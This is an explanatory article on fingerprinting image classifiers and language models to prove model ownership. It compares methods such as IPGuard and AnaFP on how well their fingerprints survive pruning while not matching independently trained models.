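# Neural network fingerprinting for proving model ownership: surviving pruning without matching unrelated models

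## What a model fingerprint is and what it has to prove

A model fingerprint is a set of test inputs computed from a trained neural network, together with the network's answer to each. A copy of the network should give the same answers even after someone modifies it, but networks that other people trained independently should not. An owner can therefore use a fingerprint as evidence in a dispute over where a network came from. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, though fingerprints for language models now exist.

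Suppose a company trains an image classifier and later finds that a competitor's camera contains a smaller network that does the same job. The company suspects that the competitor pruned a copy of its network, deleting a large share of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, often many millions of them). The competitor replies that it trained its own. The company cannot read the software in the camera, but it can show the camera pictures and record the labels it returns. Such disputes can involve a lot of money. *Characteristic Examples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which builds its fingerprints from random noise, gives the example of a thief who prunes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and claims to own the result. The paper cites a training cost of at least 4.6 million dollars for GPT-3.

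### The test

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) divides the procedure into two steps. First, the owner computes n inputs from its own network and records the label the network gives each one. This step doesn't require a suspect model. Second, the owner sends the same inputs to the suspect model and counts the number m for which it returns the recorded label. The fraction m/n is the matching rate. If it reaches a threshold t, the owner declares the suspect model derived from its own.

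Suppose the company uses 100 inputs and a threshold of 0.50. It would declare a camera that returns the recorded label 85 times a copy, because its matching rate is 0.85, but not one that returns the recorded label 9 times, for a rate of 0.09. Both figures come from an experiment by Cao and colleagues, who took 100 fingerprint inputs from a ResNet20, a small image network they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. A copy that had lost three eighths of its filters (groups of weights, explained below) matched on 85 inputs, and the most heavily pruned copy matched on 71. They also trained fifty networks of the same design from scratch, and the best match among those was 9. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.71 would have sorted all of these networks correctly.

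Blind guessing among ten labels would produce about 10 matches in 100, so the unrelated networks scored below chance. This is probably because of how Cao and colleagues made the inputs. They started with a training picture, of a ship for example, and altered it until their own network returned the label it had ranked last for the original picture. Other networks presumably still returned "ship".

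### Logits, boundaries and adversarial examples

For each label, a classifier first computes a raw score, the logit. Take a picture whose logits are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(Z(i)) / [exp(Z(1)) + exp(Z(2)) + … + exp(Z(c))],

where Z(i) is the logit of label i and c the number of labels. Here it gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the classifier returns "cat". The lead of the first label over the second, 5 minus 4, is the logit margin. A loss function measures how far the output lies from a desired label; the usual choice is the negative logarithm of that label's probability, which comes to 0.33 if the desired label is "cat" and 1.33 if it is "dog".

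A fingerprint maker lowers the loss by changing the picture, rather than the weights as in training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Moving each pixel a little way against the gradient of the loss for "dog" makes "dog" more probable. After enough steps, the logits of "cat" and "dog" become equal. The picture is then on the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which the classifier's two leading labels are tied, and one more step changes its label from "cat" to "dog".

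An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has pushed across the boundary with a small, deliberate change, which can be too faint for a person to notice. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*: for an input x with correct label y, it is the nearest input that the classifier labels as something other than y. Adversarial examples first drew attention as a way to attack classifiers. They also suit fingerprinting because the smallest change that crosses the boundary depends on the details of the particular network, so the same change often doesn't alter another network's label.

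Computing gradients requires white-box access, which means access to the weights. The owner has this for its own network but usually has only black-box access to the suspect network, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs through a camera or a paid online service. Cao and colleagues assume that the suspect returns only a label, without probabilities, so their test works on almost any product that classifies pictures.

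### Pruning, and why honest people do it

*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) set out the classic pruning method. It trains a network, sets to zero every weight whose size falls below a cut-off, and retrains the remaining weights to compensate. This reduced the image network AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, without loss of accuracy. Without retraining, AlexNet could lose half its weights, but its accuracy soon fell if more were removed.

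Removing individual weights saves memory but may not save much time, because ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, therefore remove whole filters. A filter is a block of weights that one layer slides across the image to produce one map of features. They rank the filters in a layer by the sum of their absolute weights and delete the lowest, along with their maps and the weights in the next layer that use those maps. The result is a smaller ordinary network. After pruning and retraining, their VGG-16 needed 34% fewer arithmetic operations on CIFAR-10 and made slightly fewer errors than the original, 6.60% against 6.75%. *PQuantML* (2026) describes a compromise that removes N weights from every consecutive group of M, which keeps the zeros in a pattern that hardware accelerators can exploit.

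The kind of pruning affects how well a fingerprint survives. In Cao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, copies that had lost up to 40% of their individual weights still matched on all 100 inputs. The only pruned copies that matched on fewer had lost filters. Retraining after pruning also matters because it changes the remaining weights. Large language models are no longer always retrained, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes newer methods that prune in a single pass and skip the traditional fine-tuning.

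Most pruning has nothing to do with theft. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral cut its own language model from 24 billion weights to 14 billion, then 8 and then 3, training it further after each cut. That training used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens (word fragments), while the makers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 used 15 and 36 trillion. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 14-billion-weight version scored 79.4, compared with 81.0 for its parent. A licensed customer may prune for the same reason, to fit a model onto a phone or run it more cheaply.

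A copier may also prune a network to hide that it was copied. Pruning and retraining change the weights, so comparing the files directly no longer shows that two networks are the same. They also shift the decision boundary, which can spoil a fingerprint. Yang and colleagues expect copiers to combine pruning with fine-tuning for this purpose. But the copy must still be good enough to sell. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports that, in language models with about a billion weights, removing as little as 1% of the channels in one type of layer substantially reduced quality, and later fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. An owner therefore needs a fingerprint that lasts as long as the copy remains useful. Cao and colleagues set that limit at a three-point loss of accuracy and tested no copies that lost more.

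### Base, derived and unrelated models

The base model is the owner's trained network, from which the owner computes the fingerprint. A derived model is any network made from the base model, whether by pruning, fine-tuning (further training of the existing weights) or distillation (training a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs). An unrelated model is one trained independently of the base model. Many papers call derived models "pirated", which assumes they were stolen, although a licensed pruned copy is also a derived model.

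There is evidence for including distilled networks in the derived class, even though they need not inherit any of the teacher's weights. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) compared distilled networks with normally trained networks that had the same design and starting weights. In almost every pairing, the distilled network's decision regions resembled the teacher's more closely.

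Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights count as unrelated. Architectures and datasets are often public, so two firms can download the same ones and train their own models without either having a claim to the other's. Cao and colleagues adopt the rule for this reason. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) and *IrisFP* (2026) also treat different starting weights as enough to make models independent. Wang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 fingerprints against twenty such models, whose average accuracy was 80.4%, almost the same as the base model's 80.5%.

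Twins appear to differ enough for a test to tell them apart. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that the weights of two networks from different random starts are essentially orthogonal, meaning that the two lists of weights are almost uncorrelated. The networks also disagreed on labels far more than snapshots from a single training run did. Among language models, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) could distinguish models that had seen identical data in identical order and differed only in the random start.

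Somepalli and colleagues report a less encouraging result. They sampled points on planes through trios of CIFAR-10 pictures and found that twin ResNet-18 networks gave the same label to about 80% to 87% of them, depending on the training algorithm. High agreement on ordinary pictures is unavoidable. If two classifiers each label 91% of the test pictures correctly, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 82% of them. A company that used ordinary photographs as its fingerprint would falsely accuse every rival with an accurate model. Cao and colleagues write that a classifier "can be uniquely represented by its classification boundary", but this is hard to apply to the boundary as a whole because twins share much of it. The differences that identify a network are in places that a gradient search can reach but ordinary photographs mostly miss.

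### Fingerprints and watermarks

Watermarking attacks the same ownership problem from the other end. The owner of a watermarked model changes it during training, for example by adding some abstract pictures to the training data with labels of the owner's choosing, so that the finished network gives replies that no other network has a reason to give. A fingerprint maker changes nothing and only reads off what the finished network already does. (Watermarks in machine-written text serve to trace the text, which is another problem.)

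Interfering with training can make a model less accurate. Cao and colleagues cite a case in which a watermark of only 20 pictures lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point; by comparison, a whole redesign of the architecture had gained one point. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that an owner also cannot add a watermark to a model that has already leaked or been released. An owner can compute a fingerprint years later if it still has the weights.

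A watermark has one advantage over a fingerprint, because its owner invents replies so arbitrary that an unrelated model is unlikely to give them by chance. A fingerprint relies on peculiarities the network already has, so its maker has to test unrelated networks to find out whether they share them.

### Two errors, and what a match is worth

The test can miss a copy or wrongly flag an unrelated model as one. Wang and colleagues call the matching rate on derived models robustness and the matching rate on unrelated models transferability. (Cao and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the share of derived models that the test detects at a given threshold.) In Wang's terms, low robustness leads to missed copies and high transferability leads to false accusations. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a threshold of 0.80 would have missed the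 most heavily pruned copy, which had a matching rate of 0.71, and a threshold of 0.05 would have flagged at least one of the fifty independent networks.

Wang and colleagues complain that earlier work often overlooked false accusations. The complaint is fair, because a false accusation harms someone who did nothing wrong, whereas a missed copy costs the owner some revenue. *LiteGuard* lists the likely consequences for the accused as a mistaken intellectual property claim, needless legal and compliance procedures, and damage to reputation.

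A correct match is evidence that two networks share ancestry, but only dated records can show which came first. Two networks may also match because two companies each fine-tuned the same public model, without either copying the other. Nor does a match show that copying was unauthorised. Mistral released the Ministral 3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them, so a perfect match with a pruned Ministral would not reveal wrongdoing. The test is also reliable only if the accuser is honest, since an owner could deliberately choose inputs that many networks answer alike. A low matching rate does not prove independence, because a copier may have altered the network too much for the fingerprint to detect the copying.

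Cao and colleagues take a match to mean that the suspect model is "likely pirated". They say the owner should then collect other evidence and perhaps sue. In *LiteGuard*, Yang and colleagues describe fingerprinting as an initial screening tool. They recommend following a positive result with tests on fresh inputs, comparison with other kinds of evidence and, if necessary, a ruling by a third party.

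## Why surviving pruning and not matching unrelated models conflict

Whether a fingerprint input survives pruning depends largely on how far it lies from the base model's decision boundary. An input close to the boundary can change label when the weights change slightly. An input deep inside a label's region keeps that label, but unrelated models are more likely to assign it the same one. Moving inputs further from the boundary therefore tends to make the fingerprint more robust to pruning but also more likely to match unrelated models.

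### Near the boundary and far from it

Suppose an input has logits of 4.1 for "cat" and 4.0 for "dog". Pruning changes the weights and therefore the logits. If "cat" falls by 0.1 and "dog" rises by 0.1, the pruned copy returns "dog" and the owner loses a fingerprint match. An input with logits of 9 and 2 would keep its label under the same change. If pruning moves no logit by more than ε, two logits can approach each other by at most 2ε, so an input keeps its label if its margin, the gap between its top two logits, is larger than 2ε. Heavier pruning usually increases ε, so an input needs a larger margin.

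Unrelated models can also match an input deep inside a region, even though the recorded label is usually wrong, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports distances that help to explain this, for networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from a test digit, measured as the Euclidean distance between pixel values. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first in the same direction. So a digit pushed about 20% further than necessary to fool the first network would, on average, also reach the second network's boundary.

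Crossing the second boundary produces a match only if the other network also returns the same wrong label, which does happen. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compares image networks trained on a dataset with 1,000 labels by plotting their decision regions on a common plane. The boundaries "align with each other very well", and along the gradient direction in the plot the first wrong label was "orange" for all three networks of the ResNet family. But the gradient directions of different networks were almost at right angles, so the quickest way out of a region differs from network to network, even where the regions look alike. A fingerprint maker can try to use this difference to tell networks apart.

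Networks share these boundaries partly because they learn from similar data. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* tests a perturbation made without any network, using the difference between the average picture of a 3 and the average picture of a 7 to shift each digit some way towards the other class. People could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Because there are only two labels, models that misclassify the same digit give it the same wrong label, so a fingerprint made of these pictures would have matched unrelated models between about a quarter and three fifths of the time.

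The same paper also has a counterexample, which suggests that the conflict is a tendency of real data rather than a law. It marks the digits so that two central pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier cannot use this mark, but a quadratic one can and does. Before the mark was added, adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each classifier could still be fooled, but the perturbation that fooled one did not fool the other. If a fingerprint maker could find directions that depend on what one network has learned, it could go further from the boundary without causing false matches.

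How similar two real networks' boundaries are depends on their architecture. Somepalli and colleagues found that convolutional networks of different designs had very similar decision regions, and that wider ones reproduced their regions more closely from one training run to the next. Separately trained vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, agreed on only about 70% to 75% of the sampled points even when they had the same design, compared with 80% or more for ResNet-18. False matches are therefore a greater risk between two ordinary convolutional networks, the kind that most fingerprinting experiments use. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the fingerprinting method AnaFP (described below), cite this study for the claim that boundaries are highly model-specific, but its evidence is more mixed.

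### IPGuard: a fixed margin past the boundary

Cao and colleagues place their inputs slightly past the boundary. Their method, IPGuard, starts from a picture x that the base model labels i, chooses a different label j, and changes the picture to minimise

ReLU(Z(i) − Z(j) + margin parameter) + ReLU(max Z(t) − Z(i)).

Z(i) is again the logit of label i, and the maximum covers every label t other than i and j. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The term with the margin parameter is zero when the logit of j exceeds that of i by at least that parameter. The other term is zero when no third label has a higher logit than i.

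For the earlier picture, with logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the owner might choose "ship" as the new label and 2 as the margin parameter. The objective starts at 5 − 1 + 2 = 6, and the other part adds nothing because "dog" is below "cat". After some steps, the logits might be 3, 3.5 and 4. The model now labels the picture "ship", but the lead of "ship" over "cat" is 1 short of the margin and "dog" is 0.5 above "cat", so the objective is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. When the logits reach 3, 2.5 and 5, the objective is zero and the search stops. "Ship" is then 2 ahead of "cat", and "cat" is ahead of every other label, so "ship" leads every rival by at least 2. The owner stores the picture with the label "ship" and repeats the search from other starting points until it has 100 inputs. Cao and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps per search, but most searches took only a few and none needed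 all 1,000.

Cao and colleagues started from either training pictures or random pixels, and chose j either at random or as the label with the lowest logit at the start. Training pictures with the least likely label could reach the best results. They speculate that the boundary between a picture and its least likely label is more specific to the network. Random pixels may also do worse because the regions around them have less detail specific to each network. Somepalli and colleagues plotted decision regions around shuffled pictures and found them large and smooth, with few interesting features. They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly gives nearly the same output for most images made of random pixels.

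The margin parameter controls the trade-off. Cao and colleagues varied it and computed a score that is high when a method both detects copies and clears unrelated models over a wide range of thresholds. The score first rose with the margin parameter and then fell. A larger margin raises the matching rates of both derived and unrelated models. When the margin is small, the derived models' rates rise faster, because many fingerprint points are just on the wrong side of a slightly shifted boundary. Once nearly all of those points get their original labels back, the derived models' rates can't rise much further, while the unrelated models' rates keep rising.

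On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the score had not started to fall at a margin parameter of 200, the largest value tested. The conflict may still exist there, because no unrelated networks with the base model's architecture, which are the most likely to match, were trained for lack of computing power. Logits also have no common scale. A margin of 10 may be large in one network and small in another, so an owner has to tune the parameter again for each base model.

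Cao and colleagues compared IPGuard with three standard methods for making adversarial examples, showing what happens when the examples are too close to the decision boundary or too far from it. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a set amount in a single step and often ends up far past the boundary. Its iterative version takes very small steps and stops as soon as the label changes, so it ends close to the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that gives the chosen label, with an adjustable margin like IPGuard's. The table shows matching rates on CIFAR-10, with each method at its best setting.

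| Method | Copies missing 10–40% of weights | Copies missing 1/16 to 7/16 of filters | Fifty unrelated networks, same architecture | Ten unrelated VGG16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.86–0.90 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.06–0.66 | 0.08–0.78 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.70–0.91 | 0.09–0.67 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00 |
| IPGuard | 1.00 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.01 |

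The inputs far from the boundary survived filter pruning fairly well, but one unrelated VGG16 matched on 78 of them and a genuine copy on only 74, so no threshold could accept the copy and reject the unrelated model. The inputs close to the boundary almost never matched an unrelated network, but the most heavily pruned copy matched on only 9. IPGuard's inputs left the wide gap described earlier, from 0.09 to 0.71. The copy at 0.71 had lost seven sixteenths of its filters, and its accuracy had fallen from 91% to 88%.

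On ImageNet, pruned copies that had lost up to 30% of their weights matched on all of IPGuard's inputs. Copies missing one, two and three sixteenths of their filters matched on 99%, 96% and 90% of them. Of ten unrelated networks, all with other architectures, nine matched on no inputs and a VGG16 matched on one. With inputs made by the fast gradient sign method, a copy that had lost an eighth of its filters matched on 1 in 100, whereas the unrelated VGG16 matched on 32. If only distance from the boundary mattered, the pruned copy should have matched at least as often as the unrelated network, so the direction in which an input is moved from its starting point evidently matters too.

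IPGuard did about as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack and was much faster. It generated 100 inputs in 38 seconds instead of five and a half hours on CIFAR-10, and in 4 minutes instead of eight and a half hours on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On ImageNet it took about 2 hours instead of 34, which is closer to one order of magnitude than the "orders of magnitude" Cao and colleagues describe. IPGuard saves time by letting the picture change more than necessary. On CIFAR-100 the average change was 1.29, twice the 0.64 of the Carlini-Wagner attack. This speed advantage matters less now, because Yang and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on many pictures in parallel and needed about 17 minutes for a ResNet-18 on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

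Cao and colleagues acknowledge that IPGuard works only if the base model's boundary is closer to those of its derived models than to those of other networks. Their experiments support this for pruning, fine-tuning and retraining. They expect an arms race with copiers who look for changes that move the boundary a long way with little loss of accuracy, and they suggest distillation as one possible method. A theoretical guarantee could end the arms race, but they leave that to future work.

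### AnaFP: how far past the boundary is safe

Yang and colleagues try to give such a guarantee with AnaFP, which calculates a suitable distance for each input. They start from an anchor, a training image that the base model labels correctly by a wide margin (at least 8 in their image experiments). The Carlini-Wagner attack then finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with length d. Adding this perturbation to the anchor gives a point on the decision boundary. AnaFP multiplies the perturbation by a stretch factor τ greater than 1, so the input ends up τd from the anchor and (τ − 1)d past the boundary. The owner records the base model's label for this input.

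Surviving modification puts a lower bound on τ. Let ε be the largest change that any modification of the base model causes in any logit at the fingerprint input. By the 2ε rule, the recorded label stays ahead of the anchor's original label if its lead in the base model is more than 2ε. On the boundary that lead is zero. How fast it grows beyond the boundary depends on the slope s, the length of the gradient of the logit margin at the boundary point. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, as the shortest path to a wall does, so the perturbation points in the direction in which the lead grows fastest. After a further distance of (τ − 1)d, the lead is approximately (τ − 1)sd. Requiring this to exceed 2ε gives

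τ > 1 + 2ε / (sd).

The upper bound comes from the unrelated models. Suppose that every one of them gives the anchor its original label, with a logit margin of at least G. Suppose also that none of them changes its logits by more than L per unit of distance between the anchor and the fingerprint input. (Mathematicians call L a local Lipschitz constant. A small L means a smooth network.) Over the distance τd, the original label's logit can fall by at most Lτd and a rival's can rise by at most Lτd. The margin is then still at least G − 2Lτd. As long as this is positive, every unrelated model returns the original label and none of them matches. Hence

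τ < G / (2Ld).

A suitable τ exists only if the lower bound is below the upper one. Multiplying both by d turns this condition into a comparison of distances from the anchor:

d + 2ε/s < G / (2L).

The left side is the distance to the base model's boundary plus the extra distance that protects against modification. The right side is the distance within which no unrelated model can change its label. The condition can therefore hold only if the base model changes its label earlier in this direction than every unrelated model. The fingerprint input must fit in the gap between the base model's boundary and the next one. In the MNIST measurements above, the average gap between two networks was only about a fifth of the distance to the boundary.

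Some invented numbers show how pruning can close the gap. Let d = 0.4, s = 10, G = 6 and L = 5, and suppose that light pruning moves the logits by at most ε = 0.5. The lower bound is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 and the upper bound is 6/4 = 1.5, so a τ of 1.375 satisfies both with equal room on either side. Now suppose that heavier pruning raises ε to 1.2. The lower bound rises to 1 + 2.4/4 = 1.6 but the upper bound remains at 1.5, because pruning the base model has no effect on networks that other people trained. No value of τ is left. Solving the condition for ε gives the largest logit shift that this anchor can tolerate:

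ε < (s/2) × (G/(2L) − d).

With these numbers, the limit is 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1. An anchor does better if the base model's boundary is near and its logits change steeply there, and if unrelated models are confident and smooth around the anchor.

AnaFP cannot compute the lower bound directly, because ε depends on the input's position, which depends on τ. Instead, it tries 500 evenly spaced values of τ between 1 and the upper bound and measures the logit shift at each. From the values that satisfy both bounds, it picks the one furthest from its nearer bound. If no value satisfies both, it discards the anchor. More confident anchors gave more valid fingerprints. CIFAR-10 images with a logit margin below 2.5 in the base model gave none, those with margins from 2.5 to 5 gave 3, and those with margins above 5 gave 57.

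### What remains of the guarantee

Yang and colleagues prove that an input between the two bounds matches every derived model and no unrelated one. The proof requires ε and L to be the largest values, and G the smallest, over all the derived and unrelated models that anyone could produce, which nobody can measure. AnaFP instead estimates these numbers from six sample copies and six sample unrelated networks. Even the extreme values from these samples were too demanding, so Yang and colleagues replace them with quantiles. A setting of 0.1/0.9 sets G to the margin that only a tenth of the unrelated samples fall below, and L to the rate of change that only a tenth of them exceed. A setting of 0.5/0.5 uses the median of each.

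They report how many valid inputs each setting leaves and how well those inputs separate derived models from unrelated ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen derived model has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

| Setting for G / L | Valid inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/0.9 | 0 | none |
| 0.2/0.8 | 0 | none |
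| 0.3/0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4/0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5/0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6/0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7/0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8/0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The two strictest settings left no valid inputs, and a true worst case would be stricter still, so the guarantee did not cover any input in this experiment. The fingerprint that worked had 56 inputs and used median values (the 0.5/0.5 setting), so up to half of the sample unrelated networks could violate the assumption about G, and up to half could violate the one about L. The method is still a sensible way to rank candidate inputs. A single input may match an unrelated network, but the matching rate over all 56 still separates most copies from most unrelated models.

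Loosening the quantiles helps at first because it gives the fingerprint more inputs, then hurts because the added inputs are worse. Yang and colleagues write that the AUC stays above 0.950 at 0.5/0.5 and looser settings, but their table lists 0.938 and 0.896 at the loosest settings. They advise owners to start strict and loosen the quantiles until about 20 to 100 valid inputs appear. They used 0.5/0.5 for CIFAR-10 but the stricter 0.3/0.7 for CIFAR-100, so the right setting differs between tasks.

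An input may still work when its interval is empty, because the upper bound is stricter than necessary. It requires unrelated models to keep the anchor's original label, although a model that switched to some third label wouldn't match either. The derivation also uses a factor of 2 where √2 would be enough, because L limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list of logits, and the difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times that length. Using √2 would raise the upper bound by 41% without weakening the proof. In the invented example, the bound would become 2.12, and the heavily pruned copy, which needs a τ above 1.6, would have a valid interval again.

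A non-empty interval doesn't prove success either, since several steps in the derivation are approximations:

- The lower bound assumes that the lead of the recorded label keeps growing at the slope it has on the boundary. A neural network's logits can level off or turn, and the error may grow as τ increases. The right-angle argument also requires the smallest perturbation, and the Carlini-Wagner attack finds it only approximately.
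- The proof compares the recorded label with the anchor's original label and no other. After pruning, a third label could overtake both. IPGuard's objective avoids this by keeping every third label below the original one.
- AnaFP measures L between the anchor and the boundary point, but the fingerprint input lies beyond that point. The last stretch, where an unrelated model might start to match, is not part of the measurement.
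- The six sample copies come from fine-tuning and distillation, with no pruned network among them. The estimate of ε therefore doesn't directly measure the damage that pruning does.

Leaving out pruned copies did no visible harm in the CIFAR-10 tests, where AnaFP still separated pruned copies from unrelated models perfectly. But those copies had only individual weights removed, with no retraining, and the rival methods also scored at least 0.999 on them. The result is therefore weak evidence about filter pruning, on which IPGuard did worst.

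Yang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of τ matters by comparing AnaFP with five variants. Two of them kept only anchors with a valid interval but took the valid τ nearest the lower or the upper bound. Both did slightly worse than AnaFP, which stays away from the bounds and so tolerates larger errors in the estimates. A third variant, which gave every input the same lead in probability over the runner-up, much as IPGuard uses one margin parameter for all inputs, did worse still. The last two variants set τ equal to one of the bounds for every anchor without checking the other bound, and they scored lowest. They also kept anchors that AnaFP would have discarded, so most of the benefit may come from discarding bad anchors, and less from the exact position of the good ones.

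*IrisFP* (2026) proposes gaining margin without going deeper into a region, by placing inputs near a point where the regions of all the labels meet. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives an input's recorded label a probability of 0.40. Near an ordinary boundary, the runner-up might have 0.35, a logit margin of only 0.13. *IrisFP* instead adjusts the input until the other nine labels share the remaining 0.60 equally, at about 0.07 each, which raises the margin to 1.8. By the 2ε rule, this input survives logit shifts about thirteen times as large as the one near the ordinary boundary does.

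However, pruning has more ways to change the answer here than near a single boundary, because nine labels are now equally close behind the recorded one. Points exactly at the intersection are so fragile that earlier researchers used them to detect tampering with a model, and *IrisFP* relies on moving its inputs slightly away from it. The large margin also applies only to the base model and its copies, and is of little use for predicting how unrelated models will label the input. *IrisFP* therefore tests its candidates on sample copies and sample unrelated networks, and keeps those that best separate the two groups.

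## Computing a fingerprint from the base model and making it survive pruning

IPGuard and AnaFP place their inputs a short distance past a decision boundary, while in *Characteristic Examples*, Wang and colleagues push theirs as deep into a label's region as they can. They start from random pixels, pick a label at random, and change the pixels until the base model is almost certain of that label. Without added noise, these inputs don't survive pruning very well. Adding random noise to the base model's weights during the search makes them survive much better, but unrelated models also match them more often.

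### From random pixels to a fingerprint input

Suppose the label is "strawberry". The owner fills an image with random values between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. For a network that takes ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 values. The owner then applies the same update 500 times:

new x = Clip( x − α · sign(gradient of the loss for "strawberry") ).

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every value moves by the same small step α, however strongly it affects the loss. Clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a step of 0.01, a value of 0.40 whose gradient is positive becomes 0.39. A value of 0.995 whose gradient is negative would become 1.005, so Clip sets it to 1.

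Attackers use this procedure, called projected gradient descent, to make adversarial examples, which have to stay close to a real picture. A characteristic example can be any valid image, so the search can keep lowering the loss long after the label has changed. One step moves each value in the image only slightly, but 150,000 small moves in directions that lower the loss add up to a large change in the logits.

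Wang and colleagues made 100 such inputs for each fingerprint and picked a random label for each input. Making one fingerprint takes 50,000 gradient computations. The base model returns the picked label for all 100 inputs. The owner needs the network's weights but no training pictures, which helps if the pictures are confidential or no longer available.

### What a loss of one in a million means

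The target for the loss is one in a million. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, the base model must give "strawberry" a probability of at least 0.999999. The softmax rule turns this into a statement about logits. If g(1), g(2) and so on are the leads of "strawberry" over each of the other labels, the loss equals

ln(1 + exp(−g(1)) + exp(−g(2)) + …).

For the loss to stay below one in a million, every exponential in the sum must be smaller than about one in a million, so the lead over the runner-up must exceed ln(1,000,000), which is about 13.8. If all 999 other ImageNet labels tied for second place, the lead would have to be about 20.7. The "cat" picture described earlier had a lead of 1 and a loss of 0.33. By the 2ε rule, an input with a lead of 13.8 keeps its label as long as pruning moves no logit by more than 6.9.

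In this sense the input is far from the boundary, and false matches are more likely there. Explaining AnaFP's choice of anchors, Yang and colleagues say this is because images with high logit margins show class features that independently trained models also pick up. A characteristic example has no original class to compete with the recorded one. If the search adds enough strawberry texture to the noise, another network will probably also classify the image as a strawberry.

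Wang and colleagues computed a fingerprint from VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, and tested it on VGG-19, a separately trained 19-layer network of the same family. VGG-19 returned the recorded label for 47 of the 100 inputs, while random guessing among 1,000 labels would match about 0.1. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would match 10%, twenty networks with the base model's architecture but different random starts matched on 68% of the plain inputs on average. In Cao and colleagues' comparable test, IPGuard's match rate never exceeded 9%.

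Going deep also made the inputs less robust to pruning than it should have. A copy of VGG-16 with 40% of its weights pruned matched on 60 inputs, and one with 80% pruned matched on 25. The heavier pruning reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so that copy was still about as useful as the original, but it matched on fewer inputs than the unrelated VGG-19 did.

One possible explanation is that pruning moves the logits much further on an image like this than on a photograph, by more than the 6.9 that the lead allows for. The search adjusts 150,000 values to suit one exact set of weights, so some of the lead probably comes from coincidences among those weights that pruning destroys. Retraining after pruning restores the network's outputs on photographs, but it isn't designed to restore its outputs on patterned noise.

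### Adding noise to the weights

The robust version, which Wang and colleagues call an RC-example, is made the same way, except that the owner adds a random number, drawn uniformly between −δ and δ, to each weight before computing the gradient. The update is then meant to lower the loss of this slightly altered network. The owner draws new noise at each step, so over 500 steps the image is optimized against up to 500 different networks, all close to the base model.

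The search thus lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood of networks, which limits how many of them can return a label other than the recorded one. A network that returns another label gives "strawberry" a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average loss over the noisy networks is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.69, or 1.4%, of them can return another label. Pixel patterns that work only for one exact set of weights raise the average, so the search moves away from them.

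A gradient computed from one draw of noise is unreliable, and taking its sign makes this worse because even a weak, uncertain gradient produces a full step. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried averaging the gradients from ten draws before taking the sign. Suppose the gradient for some pixel value follows a bell curve across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A single draw then has the right sign about 69% of the time, and the average of ten draws has it about 94% of the time. Averaging takes ten times as many gradient computations, or 500,000 for a fingerprint of 100 inputs.

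### Where random noise differs from pruning

The noise is meant to imitate pruning but does so only loosely. Pruning a weight of 0.02 changes it by 0.02, which is twenty times the noise bound if δ is 0.001. The noise also changes large and small weights by similar amounts, whereas pruning usually removes only the small ones. A given δ does not correspond to a particular pruning ratio, and it may have a trivial effect on a layer with large weights but a destructive effect on one with small weights.

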